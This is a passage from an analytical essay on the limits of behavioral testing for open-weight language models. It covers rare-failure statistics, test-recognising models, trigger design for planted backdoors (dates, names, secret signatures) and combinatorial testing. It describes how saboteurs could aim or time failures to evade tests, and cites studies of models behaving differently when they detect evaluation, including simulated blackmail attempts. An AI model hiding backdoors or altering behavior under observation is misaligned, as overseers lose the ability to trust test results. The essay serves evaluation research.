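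One experiment estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high reasoning setting, gives answers longer than 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. Successive cutoffs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens each kept the longest tenth of a batch, and about a third of the last batch reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling of that many would have found about one that long.

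RareTrap can build up gradually like this because length is a matter of degree. A login page either has the hole or doesn't, so a tester would first need a way to score how close an answer came to having it. Eshra and colleagues studied only overlong and repetitive output. Their prompts are also far from normal use, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. For one Nvidia model, 55% of answers were overlong when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% were when the prompts came from another model's. So Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use.

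### Kaur's limit on clean results

Most safety tests still just count failures, and Kaur proves a theorem about how much they can show. It compares a model that produces harmful output at a rate p with a better model that does so at half that rate, because safety reports most often claim reductions of 50%. After n independent clean trials, the odds that we have the worse model are multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

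which is roughly e^(−np/2) when p is small. Suppose a clean result must at least halve these odds to count as informative. The test then needs about 1.4/p trials, which is 138 when p is 1 in 100, but about 14,000 when it is 1 in 10,000 and 139,000 when it is 1 in 100,000. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 trials, the method stops working at a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate no clean result is informative by this standard, however varied the prompts are.

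The threshold depends on these choices. Ten times the budget would make it ten times lower, and comparing the model with one that never fails would halve it. Requiring a tenfold cut in the odds would raise it to about 1 in 22,000. A stricter scorer also helps, because it counts borderline answers as failures and so raises the failure rate. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the threshold, since nobody has good figures for how often these failures occur.

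Above the theorem's threshold, clean results can be strong evidence. If the worse model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean run on 520 prompts favors the better model by about 14 to 1. Even a run with a single failure would favor it by about 7 to 1, because we would expect the worse model to fail about five times. Kaur argues partly against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

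The proof assumes that trials are approximately independent and have the same probability of failure. Adaptive testers choose each prompt in light of the last answer, so their prompts are not independent trials. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so the formula still applies to repeated campaigns. When a campaign that flags 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones finds nothing, it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. Testers near the threshold will therefore gain much more from better-aimed tests than from longer ones.

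Kaur says the threshold would move if an adaptive method needed a number of answers that grew more slowly than 1/p as failures became rarer. RareTrap looks like a candidate. Each time failures become ten times rarer, it needs only about 900 more answers, while plain counting needs ten times as many as before. But Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range where they could compare it with ordinary sampling, and it requires a graded measure of failure. I expect such methods to help with some accidental failures but not others.

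The problem is worse if a model infers that it is being tested. It might then adopt one cautious policy for the whole evaluation, so a hundred thousand clean answers would all follow from a single decision. Kaur argues that the answers could then contain no more information about the model's safety than that decision does. This would tighten the limit, but Kaur doesn't claim to have proved by how much.

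### What the numbers assume

Clean tests limit the failure rate only for the mix of inputs they sampled. Suppose that 2% of the company's real tasks involve an old programming language that the test left out. Ten thousand clean tasks limit the failure rate on the other 98% to about 0.03%, but the assistant could fail on every task in the old language. The limit for all the company's work is therefore about 2%, and another million tasks from the same test wouldn't lower it below 2%. A saboteur might deliberately make the assistant fail on inputs that the testers skipped, but accidental failures aren't targeted in this way.

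Existing tests can differ a lot from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chats. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attacks, which most users don't attempt. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how realistic the imitations are. Even a realistic test may suit only one kind of user. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at another.

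The trials must also be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because many are variations on a few templates. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

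The limit also depends on how well the scorer recognizes failures. If a security scanner catches 60% of the holes in login pages, ten thousand clean tasks limit the rate of *detected* holes to 0.03% and the rate of actual holes to 0.05%. That correction is small, but if the scanner can't detect one type of hole, the test gives no limit for that type. Angell and colleagues, who used a language model as their judge, warn that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judges miss. Nazeri and colleagues scored the explosives test by looking for three phrases, so their proof only covers whether those phrases appear.

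Finally, the model in use must be the one that the testers tested. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but the answers also depend on other things. In the explosives test, Nazeri and colleagues could prove a lower bound of 4 in 10 million at a temperature (the setting for how randomly the model chooses tokens) of 1.0, but of less than one in a quadrillion at 0.2. A company that tests at one setting and deploys at another can't assume that the limit from its tests still holds. If it fine-tunes the model, the weights change and it must start testing again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about safety-critical software, where repairing a bug may introduce a worse fault and only a long new run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

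## Why a low failure rate does not rule out sabotage

Ten thousand coding tasks completed without a failure are good evidence that a model rarely fails on similar tasks, but a company worried about sabotage needs to know whether anyone has deliberately arranged a failure on any input. The failure rate is an average, so a single disastrous input barely affects it. It also doesn't show intent, since a careless but honest publisher can release a buggy model that fails often. A careful saboteur can keep the failure rate low by planting failures only on inputs that the test leaves out.

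### Aim and timing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one coding task in a million touches the program that authorizes payments, and that the assistant accidentally leaves a security hole in one task in 3,300. That is the highest plausible rate after a test of ten thousand tasks finds no failures. If the holes fall at random, one will land in the payment program about once in 3.3 billion tasks. A saboteur could instead make the assistant leave a hole in every payment task and nowhere else. It would then leave holes 300 times less often overall, but 3,300 times more often in the payment program. The test has about a 1% chance of including a payment task.

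Accidental failures cluster too, for example in an old programming language that the model never learned properly. But nothing steers those clusters toward payment code or the cases a test doesn't cover, and users will notice and complain if one affects much of their ordinary work. Attackers also have to find an accidental vulnerability before they can use it, while a saboteur knows about a planted one from the start.

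A low average failure rate also doesn't show whether many failures will happen at once. If a thousand companies use the same assistant, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a serious failure on any given day, they will have about a thousand failures between them over a thousand days, with three or fewer on nearly every day. A backdoor triggered by a date could cause the same thousand failures on one morning. The average rate would be identical, but security teams that can handle three emergencies a day would be overwhelmed.

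Accidental failures sometimes happen all at once too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Copies of the same weights share the same flaws, so they are more likely to fail together than programs that different teams wrote separately. But sabotage, unlike an accident, can be timed to do the most damage.

Past reliability is also a poor guide to future reliability when sabotage is planned for a set date. Littlewood and Strigini's even-chance rule assumes that the underlying failure rate stays the same. An assistant with a 2028 trigger would build up a perfect record through 2027, so its users would be most confident in it just before the sabotage began.

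### When the publisher takes the test first

Accidental failures generally don't depend on which tests exist. But a publisher can run a public benchmark privately and release only weights that pass.

Suppose a benchmark exposes a planted behavior in 80% of the models that contain it, and a dishonest publisher trains ten versions of a model with that behavior. If each has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The publisher releases one that passes. Outsiders who repeat the benchmark then have almost no chance of detecting the behavior, because the publisher would not have released a version that failed. They may still believe that the benchmark's detection power is 0.8 and that a pass cuts the odds of sabotage to a fifth of their previous value.

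Honest publishers also test before release and fix what they find. This is mostly good, but it can teach a model to do well on the test without improving it much elsewhere. Kaur therefore requires that a pass reflect a lasting property of the model and not just "having learned to pass." LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a July 2026 company blog post, describes a possible innocent example. Kimi K3's public coding scores were close to those of the strongest American models of the time, but on LatchBio's biology benchmarks it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. Its reasoning also kept referring to a "grader," even where there was none. The gap may partly reflect the difference between coding and biology, but the references to a grader suggest that Moonshot trained the model heavily on graded tasks, which is common and has nothing to do with sabotage.

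Outsiders seldom know what a publisher ran before release. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had such results by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, in which case nobody outside knows how many versions they discarded, or why. (The count covers only Chinese companies, so it allows no comparison with others.)

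A private test partly fixes this, since a publisher can't select for a pass on questions it has never seen. Suppose there are 200 kinds of coding task, a backdoor affects one of them, and a tester can examine 20 in depth. If the list of 20 is public, the saboteur avoids it and the tester has no chance of finding the backdoor. If the tester draws the list at random and keeps it secret, the chance is 10%. Ten testers who each draw their own secret list have a 65% chance between them, but ten who share the public list still have none. So having testers use different tests may be worth more than making any one test larger.

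Open weights help testers because the publisher can't change a downloaded file in response to a new test. A saboteur therefore has to anticipate every future test. Testers lose some of this advantage if they send their private questions through the publisher's online service, because the publisher can read the questions and prepare the next release for them.

But keeping a test private hides only its particular questions. Anyone can guess that a private coding test will consist of coding tasks, mostly with current dates and made-up company names. The 10% in the example applies only if the trigger is one of the 200 kinds of task on the tester's list. If the trigger is instead a date or the name of a real customer, a tester could examine all 200 kinds and find nothing.

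### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official emissions test for years but exceeded the legal limit almost everywhere else. To certify a new car in the United States, a driver ran it on laboratory rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds for about half an hour while instruments collected the exhaust. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was 0.07 grams per mile. The schedule was public, and manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated only a fraction of them.

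In its September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA said the software detected this test by monitoring steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, the software ran the emission controls properly, in a mode Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration," after the rollers. At other times it switched to a "road calibration," and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

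The laboratory results were accurate, and thousands of clean runs would have put a low upper bound on the failure rate in that test. But no number of runs on the same schedule would have revealed the second calibration.

Researchers discovered the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, thought American diesels were cleaner than European ones and wanted to show that diesels could be that clean. It hired engineers from West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the other, a Passat, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens had met the standard when tested on rollers in California's own laboratory. The engineers published their results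 in May 2014. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, and admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

On-road measurement worked so well because the cars ran with weaker emission controls almost everywhere except in the official test. Almost any normal drive would have exposed them, so a realistic test had a detection power near 1. Volkswagen couldn't make this behavior rare because it wanted the benefits of weaker controls whenever its customers drove.

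A model that behaved well only on benchmarks would be easy to catch by watching it do real work, the equivalent of driving the Passat to Seattle and back. The coding assistant with the 2028 trigger behaves well almost everywhere and fails only when triggered, so a company could watch it do real work for a year and see only good login pages. Realistic testing therefore helps a great deal when a behavior disappears only in tests, but not much when it is also absent from ordinary use.

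### Language models that recognize tests

*Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* demonstrates that weights can be made to behave differently on benchmarks, so someone who controls a model's training can copy Volkswagen's approach. But a language model may also learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. This is an exception to the rule that accidental failures don't depend on whether the system is being tested.

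In June 2026 Neo Research, a small lab in Singapore, published measurements of this evaluation awareness in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, the lab used a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The lab found that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored highest at nearly 80%.

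The two articles differ on what a score means. Chow describes evaluation awareness as a model's understanding that it is in a test, while The Next Web writes that Kimi K2.6 recognized the test *and* adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. The second claim is much stronger because it requires a comparison with what the model would have done had it not recognized the test, and neither article reports one. It is safer to read the scores as measures of recognition.

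Other research also finds that models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about the origin of 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's model family, newer releases did better. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can make this distinction when asked. They deliberately did not study whether models consider the question unprompted or act on their conclusions.

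The open-weight models studied in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) were weaker at recognizing tests. Of 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 71% on the same kind of measure, compared with 82% for people. Some of the models' success came from recognizing formatting. On prompts where a benchmark-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 62%, and several models that had seemed good at the task dropped to about chance.

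A model's writing is an unreliable guide to what it has recognized. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six open-weight models they examined. Yet at least 94% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. A test-awareness score based on a model's written reasoning could therefore be too low.

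### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence on behavior is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with an average of 18% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to about 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to about 12% when it said that the situation was real. The models seem to have become more careful whenever the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, not only when it mentioned a grader. Across the study's experiments, a model's skill at detecting tests was mostly a poor predictor of how much its behavior shifted.

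Experiments on Anthropic's models come closer to showing cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then remarked less often that it was in a test, and it misbehaved more. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's account of a similar experiment on another Claude model. Suppressing one such internal signal moderately increased misbehavior, while random changes had much smaller effects. Even with the signal suppressed, that model misbehaved less than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5. The clean results therefore somewhat understated the models' misbehavior, but they were still informative.

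*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the British institute that found that newer open-weight models mention being in a test more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But in one simulated office, Kimi K2.5 was about equally likely to attempt blackmail whether or not it had mentioned being tested.

Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a harmful request when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

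How much a clean result shows depends on which tests the model recognizes, not just how many. Suppose a model recognizes a random 60% of ten thousand test tasks and always behaves well on those. The other 4,000 still provide evidence, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 0.03% to about 0.075%. But if the 60% includes every task where the model might do something dangerous, the test sets no upper limit on how often it would behave dangerously.

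The rate is also weak evidence about planted behavior. Claude's score of nearly 80% isn't evidence of sabotage. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 17% shouldn't reassure anyone worried about a backdoor, because a backdoored model could fail whenever it reads a 2028 date, without knowing whether it is being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys remedies for models' awareness that they are being tested. Developers can keep information about evaluations out of the training data, but with untrusted weights that is up to the publisher. Anyone with the weights can try to suppress the awareness, but altering the model's internals goes beyond a behavioral evaluation. Testers can also make their tests resemble real use, which is how Volkswagen's cheating was exposed. Realistic tests have limits even when a model has no planted trigger. After encouraging early results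 from its tests for sabotage by models, UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

### Why people trust other software

A skeptic could object that the same argument applies to all software. A clean test can't rule out sabotage in a spreadsheet or a web browser either, because someone could have placed a failure just outside the reach of the tests. Yet companies run millions of lines of other people's code every day.

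Programmers have long known that ordinary software can hide sabotage too. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust," Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a doctored compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable file) could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. But people rarely trust software only because it passed its tests.

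With source code, a reviewer can find the part that checks passwords and read what it does with an unusual one, without having to guess the right input. A public history also shows who added each line. These protections failed at first with XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. He could then read the malicious script, and other engineers soon worked out much of what the backdoor did and which releases contained it. Someone who noticed a similar oddity in a language model would have only its weights to examine, and those can't be read like a script.

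Reproducible builds let people check that a program was compiled from its published source. Several parties compile the source independently and check that the resulting files are identical bit for bit. If the files match, a saboteur can't have altered one party's copy without also altering the source or everyone's tools. Most open-weight publishers don't release the training data and code that such a check would need. Even with them, repeating the training would cost a great deal, and small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can lead to different weights. The Olmo models are a partial exception, because their developer also publishes data, code and intermediate versions. This let Heidari and colleagues trace when the internal signal of evaluation awareness appeared, and they found it was already there before fine-tuning. Outsiders could trace the origin of a suspicious behavior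 in the same way.

Liability gives a supplier a reason not to cheat, whether or not anyone can inspect its product. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than 30 billion euros, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. The threat of liability didn't prevent that fraud, but the penalties presumably made another one less attractive. But open-weight licenses usually disclaim responsibility for what the model does, and a company may find it hard to sue a publisher in another country, or to prove that a flaw the model left in its login page was deliberate.

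The skeptic is right that the difference is one of degree. Most companies never read the source code of the software they run, and for closed programs they can't. They rely on a supplier that is bound by a contract and could lose customers. A publisher of open weights also has a reputation to protect, which is a good reason to trust it somewhat more, but that reason doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested the model.

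## How much of the trigger space testing can cover

A behavioral test can expose a backdoor only if at least one of its inputs meets the trigger. The chance of this is the test's coverage of that trigger. If a fraction q of the inputs in the test distribution meet the trigger, and the testers draw n inputs independently, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million, ten thousand prompts give about 1% coverage. The formula has the same form as the one for accidental failures, so the rule of three applies, and testers would need about three million prompts to reach 95%. But q is only the chance that a test prompt contains the trigger, and it was zero for the coding assistant's 2028 date. The trigger may be far more common in use.

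Coverage is an upper limit on detection power, because a prompt that meets the trigger may still not expose the backdoor. Suppose the assistant leaves its security hole in 90% of the tasks that meet the trigger, and the company's scanner catches 60% of those holes. Each triggered task then has a 54% chance of exposing the backdoor, so the testers need nearly twice as many prompts as the formula suggests.

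### Counting possible triggers

Testers looking for an unknown trigger don't know q, but they can count the candidate strings. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 100,000.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all at a million prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^5 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
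| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 5 tokens | 10^25 | 320 billion years |

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. On other prompts its accuracy stays at about 88%, the same as without the backdoor, so a tester looking for the phrase "would have to guess it." *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a longer trigger in Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 nine-token strings, though a tester who knew the trigger was in Latin could rule out nearly all of them.

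Testing is less hopeless than these counts can make it look. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 one-token strings and 999 two-token strings, so a hundred prompts could in theory include the whole vocabulary. Backdoors also tend to fire on some requests that don't contain the planted trigger. In the experiments of *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with one-word triggers fired on about 1% of unrelated requests, and those with five-word triggers on about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 3,000 ordinary prompts have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once, even if the testers never guess the trigger.

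Vaguer triggers can leak much more. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) rebuilt three published backdoors whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in the choice of words. On average, the backdoors fired on 76% to 89% of inputs that had the trigger and on 9% to 18% of those that didn't. A saboteur can reduce this leakage by training the model to behave normally on near misses, such as prompts that contain all but one of the trigger words.

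The counts can also make testing look too easy, because a trigger can depend on the model's situation as well as the words it reads. A tester could run all 100,000 one-token triggers through a chat interface in an afternoon. That test would miss the trigger if a saboteur had made the model respond to the word "payments" only when it is editing code and has permission to publish it.

### Environmental and secret triggers

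A backdoor with an environmental trigger does nothing unless the trigger turns up in the victim's own work, so a company can look for it by replaying a random sample of its past requests. The more often the trigger occurs in such requests, the more likely the test is to find it.

Suppose the company sends its assistant 10 million requests a year, and a saboteur wants to plant 1,000 security holes in that time. The trigger must then fire on one request in 10,000, and a replay of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of meeting it. But one hole may be all the saboteur needs. A trigger that fires on three requests in 10 million has a 95% chance of producing at least one hole during the year, and the same replay has only a 0.3% chance of meeting it. For a 95% chance of finding this trigger, the company would have to replay a whole year's requests. Replay is therefore much better at preventing frequent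 sabotage than at preventing a single act. (The saboteur also has to guess how often the condition arises in somebody else's work, and a guess that is too high may mean that the backdoor never fires.)

A secret trigger doesn't have this weakness. There are more than 10^71 strings of forty random letters and digits, so no test will include the right one by chance. The attacker could hide the trigger in text written by outsiders that a coding assistant reads, such as bug reports or the documentation of public software libraries. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) includes text from web pages, emails, documents and tools among the possible triggers, and points out that a backdoor may stay inert forever if its trigger never arrives.

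Besides guessing at triggers, the company can check what the assistant reads. If it reads only files that employees wrote, an attacker has far fewer ways to deliver the trigger string. If it reads every update to a popular library, one comment in that library could reach thousands of companies at once. Using the trigger also risks exposing it, because the string may remain in files and logs. Matsuoka warns that someone other than the original attacker could discover a trigger and use it to set off the backdoor.

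### Dates, names, topics, tools and conversations

A future date is an environmental trigger, but a replay of past requests will never contain it. There are few dates to try, so testers can give the assistant the same task on every day of the next ten years with about 3,650 prompts. If the backdoor stays on once its date has passed, one prompt dated ten years ahead may be enough. Changing only the date won't always work. A project log from 2028 would normally mention software versions that don't exist yet, and a backdoor could require both the date and an unfamiliar version number. A model that can detect tests might also detect that the date doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

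If the trigger is an organization's name, the difficulty of finding it depends on who is testing. A government institute testing on everyone's behalf would have to try the names of millions of possible targets, but the targeted company needs to try only its own, which it can include in every test with almost no extra effort. Ideally, the company would test on its real code and documents, because a model might also recognize it from its web address, its product names or the way its programmers label things.

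A topic trigger is easier to activate than an exact phrase because thousands of different prompts are about the topic. If testers list 5,000 topics and write 20 prompts on each, the 100,000 prompts will activate most triggers that are as broad as a listed topic. The testers could still miss a trigger as narrow as software for settling bond trades, or cover the right topic but score the wrong behavior. For example, checking answers about bond trading for factual errors won't reveal that the model has started to favor one bank's products.

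Tool permissions are much harder for a general tester to cover than for a particular user. An agent with 20 tools that can each be on or off has 1,048,576 possible combinations of permissions. A company may use only three of these combinations, and can cover them all by testing each one and testing again whenever it adds a tool. Public evaluations rarely use the company's setup. Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave in a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions.

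Finally, the trigger might be a sequence of events in a conversation, such as a user rejecting the assistant's code twice and then asking it to publish the third version. Replaying single requests would not reproduce this, so the company has to replay whole conversations. Even then, the recorded user replies make sense only if the model gives roughly the same answers as in the recording. If it writes acceptable code the first time, the recorded complaint no longer fits, and the tester needs a person or another model to play the user.

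### Covering combinations

Most of these cases involve several conditions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), describes how software engineers handle this problem with combinatorial testing. Suppose testers describe the assistant's situation by ten factors, such as the year, the programming language and the set of tools, and choose four values for each. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, complete situations, but 30 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values, such as the year 2028 with Python.

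Thirty tests are enough because each one sets all ten factors and therefore covers 45 pairs of values. There are only 720 pairs to cover, so the tests can include all of them even if some repeat.

| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Well-chosen tests needed | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two values together | 720 | 30 | 145 |
| Every three values together | 7,680 | 151 | 914 |
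| Every four values together | 53,760 | 657 | 2,256 |

Kuhn and colleagues apply the same idea to the order of events. This could help test for triggers that build up over a conversation. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests are enough to put any three of them in every possible order, and 72 are enough for any four.

The method works well against accidental faults because they usually depend on few factors. In one web browser that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, a single factor was enough to cause 29% of the failures, two were enough for 76%, and three for 95%. No failure in the systems they reviewed needed more than six factors. They suggest this is partly because few decisions in a program depend on many variables at once. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on at most three.

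Nobody has shown that language models follow the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies related ideas to neural networks, states as an assumption that most failures come from interactions among a few factors. Language models don't have explicit decision points like those in aircraft software, so the old figures are only suggestive.

A saboteur can break the pattern by making the trigger depend on many factors. The 657 tests that cover every combination of four values have at most about a 1% chance of including a randomly chosen combination of eight values, and about one chance in 1,600 for a combination of all ten. Complicated triggers take more work to plant. When Kaneko trained models to respond only to prompts containing every string in a set of up to ten, larger sets required more training examples. But this is unlikely to deter a publisher, which can generate as many examples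 as it likes.

Engineers have tried combinatorial testing against deliberate sabotage in computer chips. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* (Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, 2016) simulated an encryption circuit with a hidden malicious part that checked eight of the 128 bits in the encryption key. When those eight bits matched a chosen pattern, the circuit stopped encrypting correctly. A saboteur could choose among about 366 trillion such triggers, but 17,544 tests cover all of them. In the experiments, these tests set off each eight-bit trigger dozens or hundreds of times, while a set of 11 tests that covered only pairs of bits usually missed the trigger.

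The figure of 366 trillion also makes the search look harder than it is. Any particular eight-bit pattern turns up in one random key out of 256, so q is 1/256, and 17,544 random tests should include it about 69 times. Voyiatzis and colleagues found much the same when they tried random tests, which did about as well as the carefully chosen ones but weren't guaranteed to cover every pattern.

The guarantee holds only if the saboteur's trigger uses few bits. Voyiatzis and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that a more complicated trigger would need extra circuitry, which ordinary design tools and tests would reveal. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a later method for locating such circuits, which also works only for triggers up to a set length, eight in its case study. Language models offer no comparable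 warning sign, because a backdoor with a nine-token trigger need not make the file any larger. The chip testers could also compare every output with that of a trusted encryption program. A company that downloads a language model has no trusted copy, so it must recognize a bad answer without knowing what a sound version of the model would have written.

A saboteur can also use a factor that the testers didn't list. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which examines tests of models that answer questions about images, shows that what it means to cover every pair depends on how testers define the factors. If they treat all altered versions of an image as values of one factor, and do the same for the text, covering all pairs means trying every altered image with every altered text. If they split each alteration into its type and its strength, they can cover all pairs with fewer tests, but without trying all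 of those combinations. So a claim that a test covered every pair means little without the list of factors and values.

Testing can miss a trigger even when it depends on a listed factor. Time has too many values to test them all, so Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing the day into ranges and testing a few times from each. In their example of a door that opens during office hours, 4:00 and 7:03 in the morning should be interchangeable because the rule treats them alike. An honest programmer is most likely to make a mistake near 9:00, when the rule changes, but a saboteur can choose 4:13 because nobody has a reason to try it.

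Combinatorial testing is still worth doing when it takes only 30 prompts. The assistant's backdoor needs only a 2028 date and a login page, so those 30 prompts would include its trigger if the testers had listed both conditions.

### What cryptography makes possible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography.

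"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature and keeps the private key. Anyone who pays the company for help can then change a few unimportant digits in an application so that they form a valid signature, and the model will approve the loan. The bank could test the model on millions of ordinary applications without ever producing a valid signature.

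A forty-character password would also defeat such tests, but anyone who saw it in use could copy it. A signature is safer for the attacker because one made for a particular loan application doesn't work for another. The model also contains only the public key, so even someone who reads its weights can't work out a valid trigger. That person might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide in this version.

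In principle, no testing method can find every possible backdoor, but this doesn't show that saboteurs use backdoors of this kind. The trigger is a secret signature, so the attacker must deliver it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that testing will miss a backdoor that must fire by itself in 2028, or one that also fires on 1% of unrelated requests.

Kaneko proves that data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can't produce this kind of cryptographic protection. The attacker adds training examples that pair triggered inputs with bad answers and other inputs with normal ones. If the model learns the rule for recognizing triggers from these examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it in the same way. A rule too hard for any efficient learner is also too hard for the poisoned model to learn.

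In one experiment, Kaneko used lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognized it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers, both groups did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

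This is of limited help to testers, because the defender starts with examples of the trigger, which testers of an unknown model lack. A defender who has the weights can search for strings that seem likely to set off the backdoor and use them to get examples. In Kaneko's experiments this worked well when the trigger required one or two strings, but mostly failed when it required ten. The search also goes beyond behavioral testing. A tester who can only submit prompts still has to guess a forty-character password, however the saboteur planted it.

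The proof also restricts a dishonest publisher less than it does an outsider who slips doctored documents into the training data. A publisher can edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors rely on methods like these. One team has built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

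## How often behavioral tests find planted behavior

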